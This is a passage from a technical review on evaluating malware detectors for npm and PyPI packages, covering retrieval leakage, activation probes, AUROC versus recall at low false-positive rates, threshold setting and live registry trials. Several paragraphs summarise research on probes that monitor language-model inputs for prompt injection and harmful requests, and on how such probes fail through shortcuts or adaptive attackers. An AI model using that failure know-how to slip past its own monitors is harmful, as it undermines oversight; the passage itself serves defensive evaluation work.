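On the npm benchmark, SocketAI, which uses no outside evidence, had a recall of 44.41%, compared with 93.82% for IntelGuard. Both used GPT-4.1 mini, so contamination of the model is unlikely to explain the difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that the 49-point gap comes entirely from how each system structures the model's evidence, and they attribute most of it to retrieval.

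*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, the IntelGuard paper, suggests that retrieval played a much smaller part. In its test on 1,028 malicious npm packages, IntelGuard missed 24 (97.7% recall), while direct prompting without any reports missed 44 (95.7%). SocketAI's recall on the same dataset was 43.6%. Retrieval therefore seems to have added about two points, although the comparison is imperfect because the direct prompting used models from the GPT-4o family.

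The PyGuard study supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 alone caught 94.7% of the study's 809 malicious npm packages, and its accuracy was 96.7%, compared with 98.1% for PyGuard. The patterns mined from Python therefore added only 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and most of PyGuard's apparent transfer to JavaScript came from the language model's existing abilities.

SocketAI's low recall probably has more to do with its other design choices. It has the model write initial reports on each file, criticise them, and then produce a final report. In the second stage, the model is instructed to challenge assumptions and justify any risk score above 0.5, the threshold for flagging a package. Guo and colleagues found that this stage often led the model to drop correct detections. Their version also read at most 20 files per package, so it never read some payloads.

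The original SocketAI did far better. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* reports 99% precision and an F1 of 97% with GPT-4, which implies a recall of about 95%. That test used a different model and left out very large packages to save money. The 44% result comes from one reconstruction on a cheap model, so it is weak evidence against prompting in general.

### Does IntelGuard's store describe the test packages?

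IntelGuard's store of reports very likely describes some of the packages in the npm benchmark. To build the store, the IntelGuard team took the names of confirmed malicious npm and PyPI packages from OSV, a public vulnerability database. They searched the web for each name and version and collected 8,024 pages, of which 4,420 contained malicious code with an expert's explanation. OSV was also one of the two sources of advisories for the npm benchmark, so IntelGuard could retrieve a report about the package it was being tested on.

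IntelGuard's team excluded packages used to build the store from its own test sets. Guo and colleagues report no such check for the npm benchmark, though five people, including the lead author, worked on both papers and were well placed to run one. That is no sign of bad faith, but IntelGuard came first in a comparison run by some of its own developers, while an outside group's system, which Guo and colleagues had rebuilt, came last on recall.

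Suppose the store describes a share o of the malicious packages and IntelGuard caught all of those. Its recall on the rest would be

$$R_{\text{rest}} = \frac{0.938 - o}{1 - o}$$

This is 88% if the store describes half of the packages and 69% if it describes 80%. The store's size doesn't rule out such a high share, because one report can cover a campaign of hundreds of packages.

In practice, the inflation is probably much smaller. IntelGuard's recall was higher on the npm test that excluded packages in the store (97.7%) than on the benchmark (93.8%). If direct prompting already catches about 95% of npm malware, leaked reports can't add much. They could matter more for obfuscated code, where retrieval cut the number of missed packages from 880 to 28, according to the IntelGuard paper.

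Excluding the exact test packages from a detector's retrieval data can still leave reports on related packages. GPT-4o-mini classified the npm package `anoularjs` as benign because it only made a web request and sent no sensitive data. IntelGuard caught it by matching the contacted domain with a report on `angulerjs`, a package from the same kind of name-imitation campaign. This is a good use of retrieval if the report came out before the attacker uploaded `anoularjs`, but otherwise the test gave IntelGuard information that a real scanner would not have had at the time of the upload.

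IntelGuard's test across years has the same problem. Guo and colleagues used one store of reports for every year, so the system could look up reports from 2024 while judging malware from 2021. Its steady recall over the years therefore does not establish their conclusion that retrieved evidence does not age. As with GuardDog's rules, a fair test would run each year's version on the next year's packages.

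### Neurons that respond to malicious packages

A model may contain useful information about a package that its written answer does not reflect, and researchers can use a probe to try to recover it. A related approach is to look for individual neurons that affect the verdict.

*Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters, using 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign PyPI packages. The researchers identified neurons that helped or hindered malware detection in each model and, as a control, changed those neurons' activity. Amplifying the helpful neurons and suppressing the hindering ones could raise accuracy. Doing the reverse made the model give nearly every package the same label. The size and consistency of the effects depended heavily on the model.

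These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the neurons influence the verdict. But they don't establish that the neurons respond to malicious behaviour, since a neuron that responds to small packages or missing documentation could also change the verdict.

Another possibility is that some neurons simply make the answer "malicious" more likely for any input. If a model labels too many packages benign, a general push toward "malicious" will raise its accuracy. Comparing AUROC before and after the intervention would show whether the model also got better at ranking malicious packages above benign ones.

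### Probes on vulnerable code

The best-controlled evidence on code concerns accidental security flaws, not malware. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one fixed. Both functions in a pair come from the same project and do nearly the same job, which removes most of the shortcuts a detector could use to tell a throwaway upload from a popular library. All code from a given project was kept on the same side of the train-test split.

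The probes had AUROCs of 0.77–0.85 across five models when tested on new projects with the four types of flaw used in training. When Wiryadi asked the same models for a yes-or-no answer, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

He then tested the probes on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. They scored the vulnerable function above its fix in 61–67% of cases, where chance is 50%. So the probes learned something that transfers to new types of flaw, but not nearly enough for a reliable detector. A fix often adds a check, which makes the function longer, so it would be worth testing how well function length alone ranks the pairs.

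The probes' advantage over prompting depended on how Wiryadi scored the models' answers. The models usually wrote the same word for both functions in a pair, so their written answers could not rank the two. When he let the models reason first and used the probability of "yes" as the score, prompting ranked 45–58% of the pairs correctly, and the probe was significantly better for only one of the five models. Comparing a probe's continuous score with a written verdict can therefore overstate the probe's advantage.

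### Lessons from malicious prompts

Two studies show how a probe can score almost perfectly for the wrong reason. They test for harmful requests or hidden instructions in a language model's input rather than for malware in code, but the method is the same.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to recognise when an attacker had added a banner with instructions to a web page. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the instructions with gibberish of the same length, in the same font and position. The probe separated these pages from clean ones about as well as before, and they could not show that it ranked malicious banners above gibberish better than chance. The probe may be detecting only the presence of a banner, but with just 20 test sequences, the result does not prove that it ignores the banner's meaning.

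To detect instructions hidden in text, the team tried a classifier that used four numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean version. Its AUROC was 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probes. Every attack added text, so the difference in length was enough to identify the attacks. A real detector wouldn't have the clean version, but the result shows that the attacks in the test set could be detected without reading the instructions.

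In *False Sense of Security*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated why probes for harmful requests fail on new data. They tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on random splits, but they caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. Larger models did not reliably help.

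The team then ran three checks:

- A simple classifier based on word sequences was usually more than 95% accurate in the random splits, so those scores required little understanding.
- They replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8–37% of these as harmless. After rewording, they recognised 83–100%.
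- On harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40–80% of the time.

The probes had evidently learned phrasing and vocabulary that differed between the collections. Part of the sharp drop in accuracy on new data could also come from a badly placed threshold, since the team didn't report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. But a poor threshold can't explain why rewording a harmless request so often changed the probes' verdict.

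Probes can be useful despite these problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and the team needed both a better design and more varied training data. The best probes performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost a tiny fraction as much to run, but they remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them.

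The problem with long inputs probably applies to packages too. Many probes average their scores over all the tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. If 50 malicious tokens score 5 each and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.5 in a 500-token script but only 0.025 in a 10,000-token library. The team solved this by using the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text instead of the average.

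### Controls for each design

For a detector that prompts a model, an evaluator should ask for:

- The exact model version, its training cut-off and the publication date of every test package.
- Recall and the false positive rate before and after the cut-off, with an older model and a rule-based tool for comparison.
- A test in which the model receives only the package's name and version. If it recognises malware much better before the cut-off than after it, it has probably memorised some of the names.
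- A test with new names and addresses in both classes.

A retrieval system needs these checks as well, along with some for its store:

- The publication date of every report, with each test package limited to reports that came out before its upload.
- Separate results after removing reports on the same package and after removing reports on the same campaign.
- The same model, code slices and threshold with retrieval switched off, and again with randomly chosen reports. The second comparison shows whether the content of the reports helps or the model just flags more code when its prompt contains malware.

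For a probe or fine-tuned classifier, the evaluator should ask for:

- A split by campaign and project before anyone chooses layers, neurons or settings.
- Simple classifiers trained on the same split, using word counts or package size, and the same model's prompted answer as a continuous score.
- Pairs of packages that differ only in the payload, such as an install script that sends a password file and one of the same length that reads a harmless setting. The AUROC between these two groups matters more than the AUROC against ordinary packages.
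- Results on a source or family left out of training, with both AUROC and recall at the original threshold.
- Short and long packages in both classes, including small payloads inside large libraries.

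## Choosing a threshold and running a live trial

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can be unusable in practice. Suppose a registry receives 100,000 new packages, 100 of them malicious. The scores of benign packages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of malicious packages follow one with mean d and the same spread. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

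where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUROC of 0.99 requires a d of about 3.29. If F is the false positive rate and π is the base rate, the share of packages that are malicious, the threshold t, recall R and precision are

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1-F) \qquad R = \Phi(d - t) \qquad \text{Precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here π is 0.1%, which gives these results:

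| False positive rate | Threshold | Malware caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.28 | 98 | 9,990 | 1% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 83 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 33 | 10 | 77% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, a reviewer has to read about 13 flagged packages to find one that is malicious. At 0.1%, the workload is manageable, but the detector misses 42 of the 100 malicious packages.

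### What AUROC averages over

AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01, so nearly all of the 0.99 comes from thresholds that would raise at least 1,000 false alarms. A detector that caught no malware at false positive rates below 1% and all of it at higher rates would also have an AUROC of 0.99.

Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different recall at low false positive rates. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) compared several detectors on the same data from compiled Windows programs. A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.982 and a group of decision-tree models had 0.986. Over false positive rates up to 0.1%, the tree models had an average recall of about 61% and the logistic regression had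 roughly zero.

There is similar evidence from detectors of harmful prompts, which are a different problem from malware. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested three ways of recognising such prompts from a language model's activations, and also some existing safety classifiers. The last column shows what the normal curves above would predict from the AUROC:

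| Detector of harmful prompts | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Predicted recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method 1 (average of 12 models) | 0.982 | 79.7% | 74% |
| Method 2 (average of 12 models) | 0.975 | 70.6% | 67% |
| Method 3 (average of 12 models) | 0.962 | 60.7% | 57% |
| Safety classifier with 9 billion parameters | 0.94 | 30% | 45% |

The three methods have nearly the same AUROC, but their recall differs by up to 19 points. Most of that difference is expected, because when AUROC is near 1, a small change in it corresponds to a large change in recall. But the safety classifier's recall was much lower than its AUROC predicts, so AUROC can't replace a direct measurement of recall at a low false positive rate.

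### The base rate

AUROC also does not account for how rare malware is. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector in the example would have a precision of 99% with equal numbers of malicious and benign packages, compared with 8% in the registry.

Tegegn and Rubin measured this effect on their six Android tools by removing malware from the test sets until it made up 10% of the apps instead of 50%. Precision fell, and F1 dropped by 19.7% on average. On their main collection, the drop ranged from 11.5% to 26% depending on the tool, so the share of malware can also change which tool looks best. Their published error rates suggest that these drops are in percentage points.

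Malware makes up far less than 10% of the packages in a registry. The six tools had an average recall of 73.9% and an average false positive rate of 8.9%. At those rates, precision would be 89% if half the samples were malicious, 48% if a tenth were, and less than 1% if one in a thousand were.

### Setting the threshold before the test

To report recall at a chosen false positive rate, researchers often pick the threshold on the test set, which is a form of leakage. Nguyen and colleagues found that this could change the reported recall by more than 30% in relative terms.

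The false positive rate can also miss its target. When the team set one detector's threshold on separate validation data, aiming for 0.09% to stay below 0.1%, the rate on the test set was 0.15%. They advise against trusting any result where fewer than 100 false positives are expected. By that rule, testing at a false positive rate of 0.1% requires 100,000 benign packages. The npm benchmark has 7,288, which is enough only for rates of about 1.4% and above.

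Even without any shift, a threshold that lets through exactly 0.1% of the benign validation packages will exceed 0.1% on new ones about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a way to allow for this. Take n benign packages that played no part in training, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the k-th score as the threshold. The chance that the true false positive rate exceeds the target α is at most

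$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j}$$

The threshold can be set at the k-th lowest score among the benign packages, where k is the smallest rank that keeps the probability of exceeding the target false positive rate below an acceptable level δ, such as 5%. With 100,000 benign packages and a target of 0.1%, this means letting 83 of them score above the threshold instead of 100.

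The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) benign packages, which is 2,995 for this target. With only that many, the threshold has to be the highest benign score, and the detector in the example would typically catch about 40 malicious packages instead of 58. The guarantee also assumes that the packages are independent, which is false if some are near-duplicates, and that they come from the same distribution as future packages, which is false under distribution shift.

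### How many alerts people can read

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives. An earlier survey of registry operators, cited in *CHASE* (2026), also found that false positives were a major barrier to automatic scanning. In tests by Vu and colleagues, scanners flagged between 14.9% and 79.5% of benign packages even when they read only `setup.py`, a Python package's installation script. Requiring more alerts before flagging a package lowered recall and still left many false alarms.

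*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) bases its choice of threshold on how much time people have to review alerts. PyPI's maintainers had told researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week on alerts, at roughly a minute each. A company's security team has fewer packages to watch and can tolerate a higher false positive rate. The paper therefore uses one detector with two thresholds, one for PyPI and one for a large software company.

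### The PyPI trial

The detector is an XGBoost classifier that extends SAP's features with counts of sensitive function calls, suspicious sequences of behaviour and signs of obfuscation. Over 37 days in spring 2025, the team collected 91,949 new PyPI releases that contained source code. The team later labelled the releases using PyPI's and OpenSSF's records of malicious packages and its own review of everything the detectors flagged. This gave 216 malicious releases, or 0.23%.

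| Target false positive rate | Malware caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 42.6% | 53.2% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 83.3% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 90.7% | 2.1% |

At the 0.1% target, which Montaruli and colleagues chose for PyPI, the detector found 2.48 malicious releases a day and raised 2.18 false alarms. They calculate that reviewing the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, which is within the time the maintainers have available. But maintainers would have to review the correct alerts too, which brings the total to 33 alerts a week, or about 33 minutes. The 0.05% setting, with 21 alerts a week, is closer to what the maintainers could manage.

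The table also shows when a looser threshold stops being worthwhile. Going from 0.1% to 1% catches 88 more malicious releases and adds 700 false alarms, or about eight for each extra release caught. Going from 1% to 10% catches only 16 more and adds over 500 false alarms for each.

At the 10% target, the number of false alarms differs from 10% of the benign releases by at most ten. This suggests the team chose this threshold, and possibly others, using the trial's own labels, so the recall figures may be slightly too high. The effect is probably small because the trial included over 90,000 benign releases.

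Results on the curated corpus, MalwareBench, had been much more misleading. A version of the detector had 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate in cross-validation there, but recall at the same rate was about 69% in an earlier live collection of 122,398 releases over 80 days.

### The company trial

For the second trial, the company supplied a list of 584 Python packages that its products depend on. These had 1,596 releases during the same 37 days. The detector raised 46 alerts, or 1.24 a day, at the threshold that gave a 10% false positive rate on PyPI. None of the releases was known to be malicious, so every alert was false and the trial could not measure recall.

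The false positive rate was 2.9% rather than 10%. The threshold was the same in both trials, but the mix of benign packages was different. A company's dependencies are probably more established than the average upload and look less like malware to this detector. A team should therefore set its threshold on the packages it will scan. Here the company could have used the looser 30% setting, which would have raised only 3.5 false alarms a day.

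### PyFEXScan and other live trials

Wang and colleagues ran PyFEXScan on 50,427 PyPI packages over 90 days from August 2025. It flagged 222, and the team confirmed 212 as malicious, for a precision of 95%. In eight of the ten false alarms, the language model's written reasoning correctly described the package as harmless, but its final answer was "malicious". Checking that the reasoning and the answer agree might remove most of these errors. The other two false alarms came from sample code in tools for security testing.

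Two detectors from earlier sections, MalGuard and PyGuard, have also had live trials on PyPI:

| Detector | Scanned | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Precision | Confirmed per 10,000 scanned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyGuard | 8,249 | 233 | 219 | 94% | 265 |
| PyFEXScan | 50,427 | 222 | 212 | 95% | 42 |
| MalGuard | 64,348 | 144 | 113 | 78% | 18 |
| XGBoost at 0.1% | 91,949 | 173 | 92 | 53% | 10 |

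The detectors should not be ranked by precision, because precision depends on how much of the scanned code is malware. Guo and colleagues found malware in at least 2.7% of the packages PyGuard scanned, more than ten times the known share in the XGBoost trial. PyGuard's false positive rate was up to 0.17%, about twice the XGBoost detector's 0.09%. With PyGuard's share of malware and the same recall and false positive rate, the XGBoost detector's precision would have been 93%.

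It isn't clear why the shares differ so much. The trials took place at different times, and one counted releases while the others counted packages. A large campaign can also raise the share temporarily. In March 2024, for example, PyPI suspended new uploads because of a flood of malicious packages, according to *CHASE*. Almost any detector would have high precision on such a day.

Precision also depends on what counts as malicious. Six of MalGuard's 31 false alarms were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. Gao and colleagues treated them as harmless but still reported them to PyPI. Counting them as malicious would raise precision from 78% to 83%.

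### Estimating what the detector missed

Reviewers in a live trial normally read only the flagged packages, so they can calculate precision but not recall. Recall also depends on how many malicious packages the detector missed, which reviewers don't check for. The 212 malicious packages that PyFEXScan found could be nearly all the malware in the stream or a small part of it.

The obvious remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged packages. If a sample of m contains no malware, the share of malware among all U unflagged packages is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. For a detector that caught T malicious packages, recall is then at least

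$$\frac{T}{T + 3U/m}$$

In the example at 0.1%, the detector catches 58 malicious packages and leaves 99,842 packages unflagged. An audit of 1,000 unflagged packages would probably find no malicious ones, and the team could then conclude only that recall is above 16%, although it is actually 58%.

Reading packages that scored just below the threshold finds many more misses than reading a random sample. About 924 packages in the example score between the 1% and 0.1% thresholds, and 25 of them are malicious. A random audit of the same size would find 0.4 on average. With these 25 misses, recall is at most 58 / (58 + 25), or 70%. A smaller random sample of the low-scoring packages is still worthwhile, since any malware that the detector can't distinguish from ordinary code will be among them. Mixing both samples with the flagged packages helps keep reviewers from knowing which ones the detector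 flagged.

Later takedowns provide another upper limit on recall. The XGBoost detector's recall at the 0.1% setting is 42.6% rather than 100% because PyPI and OpenSSF had records of malicious releases that it missed. The true recall is probably lower because some malware remains undiscovered. A fairer estimate would take only the malware that other people found without the detector's help and measure the share that the detector had flagged.

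Wang and colleagues also compared PyFEXScan's verdicts with the packages PyPI had removed. They found that it had missed tools that try large numbers of Instagram or AWS account names to see which exist. They don't say how many it missed, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on recall.

Takedowns can take years. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole AWS credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. A team can publish its first results immediately and update the list of misses after, say, six and twelve months. Someone should read the removed packages, because registries also remove packages for reasons other than malware.

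### Recalibrating after a shift

Suppose that new uploads start to use a popular framework that raises the detector's scores by half a standard deviation. The effect depends on whether malicious scores rise as well:

| Situation | AUROC | Malware caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the shift | 0.99 | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| All scores rise, old threshold | 0.99 | 76 | 479 | 14% |
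| All scores rise, new threshold | 0.99 | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| Only benign scores rise, old threshold | 0.976 | 58 | 479 | 11% |
| Only benign scores rise, new threshold | 0.976 | 38 | 100 | 28% |

A new threshold fully restores the detector's performance if all scores rise equally. If only benign scores rise, a new threshold brings false alarms back down, but the detector then misses a third of the malware it used to catch.

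A sudden change in the number of daily alerts is often the earliest sign that the data has shifted. It could also come from a new malware campaign, so someone has to read some of the alerts before changing anything. Raising the threshold during a campaign would hide malware when it is most common.

To recalibrate, a team can score a recent batch of packages, read them from the highest score down, and remove the malicious ones. It then sets the threshold from the remaining benign scores, using the method described above, and checks the result on the next batch.

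Skipping the review can cause a large error. Suppose a team assumes that malware is too rare to matter and sets the threshold to flag the top 0.1% of all packages. In the original example, that would flag 100 packages, 50 of them malicious. The false positive rate would be 0.05%, half the intended 0.1%, and recall would fall from 58% to 50%. That threshold may still be a good choice if the team has time to check exactly 100 alerts.

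Recalibration can't fix some false alarms. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes a detector for malicious Office documents that kept flagging 58 harmless files that were critical to a business. Their scores were so high that a threshold above them would have labelled almost every file benign. For a few known files, exempting each one by its exact hash works better, as long as the exemption ends when the file changes.

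### A template for reporting results

The entries below use the example detector at the 0.1% setting, with invented dates and an invented follow-up:

| What to report | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Packages scanned | All 100,000 new releases from 1 to 31 March, including tiny packages |
| Detector | Version 2.1, trained on packages and labels available by 31 December |
| Threshold | 3.09, set for a 0.1% false positive rate on benign releases from January and February |
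| Results on a dated test set | AUROC 0.99; recall 83% at 1% false positives and 58% at 0.1% |
| Alerts | 158 flagged, 58 confirmed malicious, 100 false alarms, none unresolved |
| Precision | 37% (95% interval 30–44%, treating packages as independent) |
| Measured false positive rate | 0.10% |
| Workload | 5 alerts a day, about a minute each |
| Campaigns | The 58 malicious releases came from 15 campaigns |
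| Audit of unflagged releases | All 924 just below the threshold (25 malicious) and 1,000 of the rest at random (none malicious) |
| Later takedowns | Five more misses by 30 September |
| Recall | At most 66% (58 of 88 known malicious releases) |
| Changes during the trial | None to the model, threshold or rules |

If the team changes the threshold partway through the trial, it should report the two periods separately. It should also report separate results for groups of packages with very different false positive rates, such as established libraries and first uploads from new accounts. The full list of scores and verdicts is worth publishing so that other researchers can recalculate recall as more of the malware is discovered.
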